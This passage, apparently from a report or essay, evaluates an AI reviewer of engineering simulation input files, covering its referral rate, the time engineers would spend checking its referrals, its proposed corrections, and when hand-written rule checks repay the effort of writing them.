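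If one file in ten is faulty, a reviewer with these rates sends 92.5 of every 100 files to a person. At an assumed 20 minutes per file, an engineer would spend about 31 hours checking them, compared with 33 hours for all 100. Only one referral in nine would concern a real fault, and an engineer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to skim. The model also proposed corrections for the 12 faulty files. Seven corrections passed the existing checks, but one of those also changed an unrelated setting. The researchers left the reviewer out of the main system because it fell short of the minimum standard they had set in advance, which included approving at least 11 valid files.

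With only 12 valid files, the true approval rate could be as high as 35%. Even then, about 68 of every 100 files would go to a person. A fixed check that compares the injection rate in the file with the rate in the request takes almost no time and rarely raises a false alarm, so it makes sense to add a rule for each recurring contradiction as soon as someone finds it.

Writing rules also takes expert time, and how much time they save depends on how often the same kind of job comes up. If a set of rules takes 40 hours to write and test, and saves 20 minutes of review per simulation, it recovers that time after 120 simulations. An engineering firm that runs the same analysis every week would reach that number in a little over two years, and one that runs it every day in about four months. For a one-off simulation, the engineer would do better to read the whole input file.
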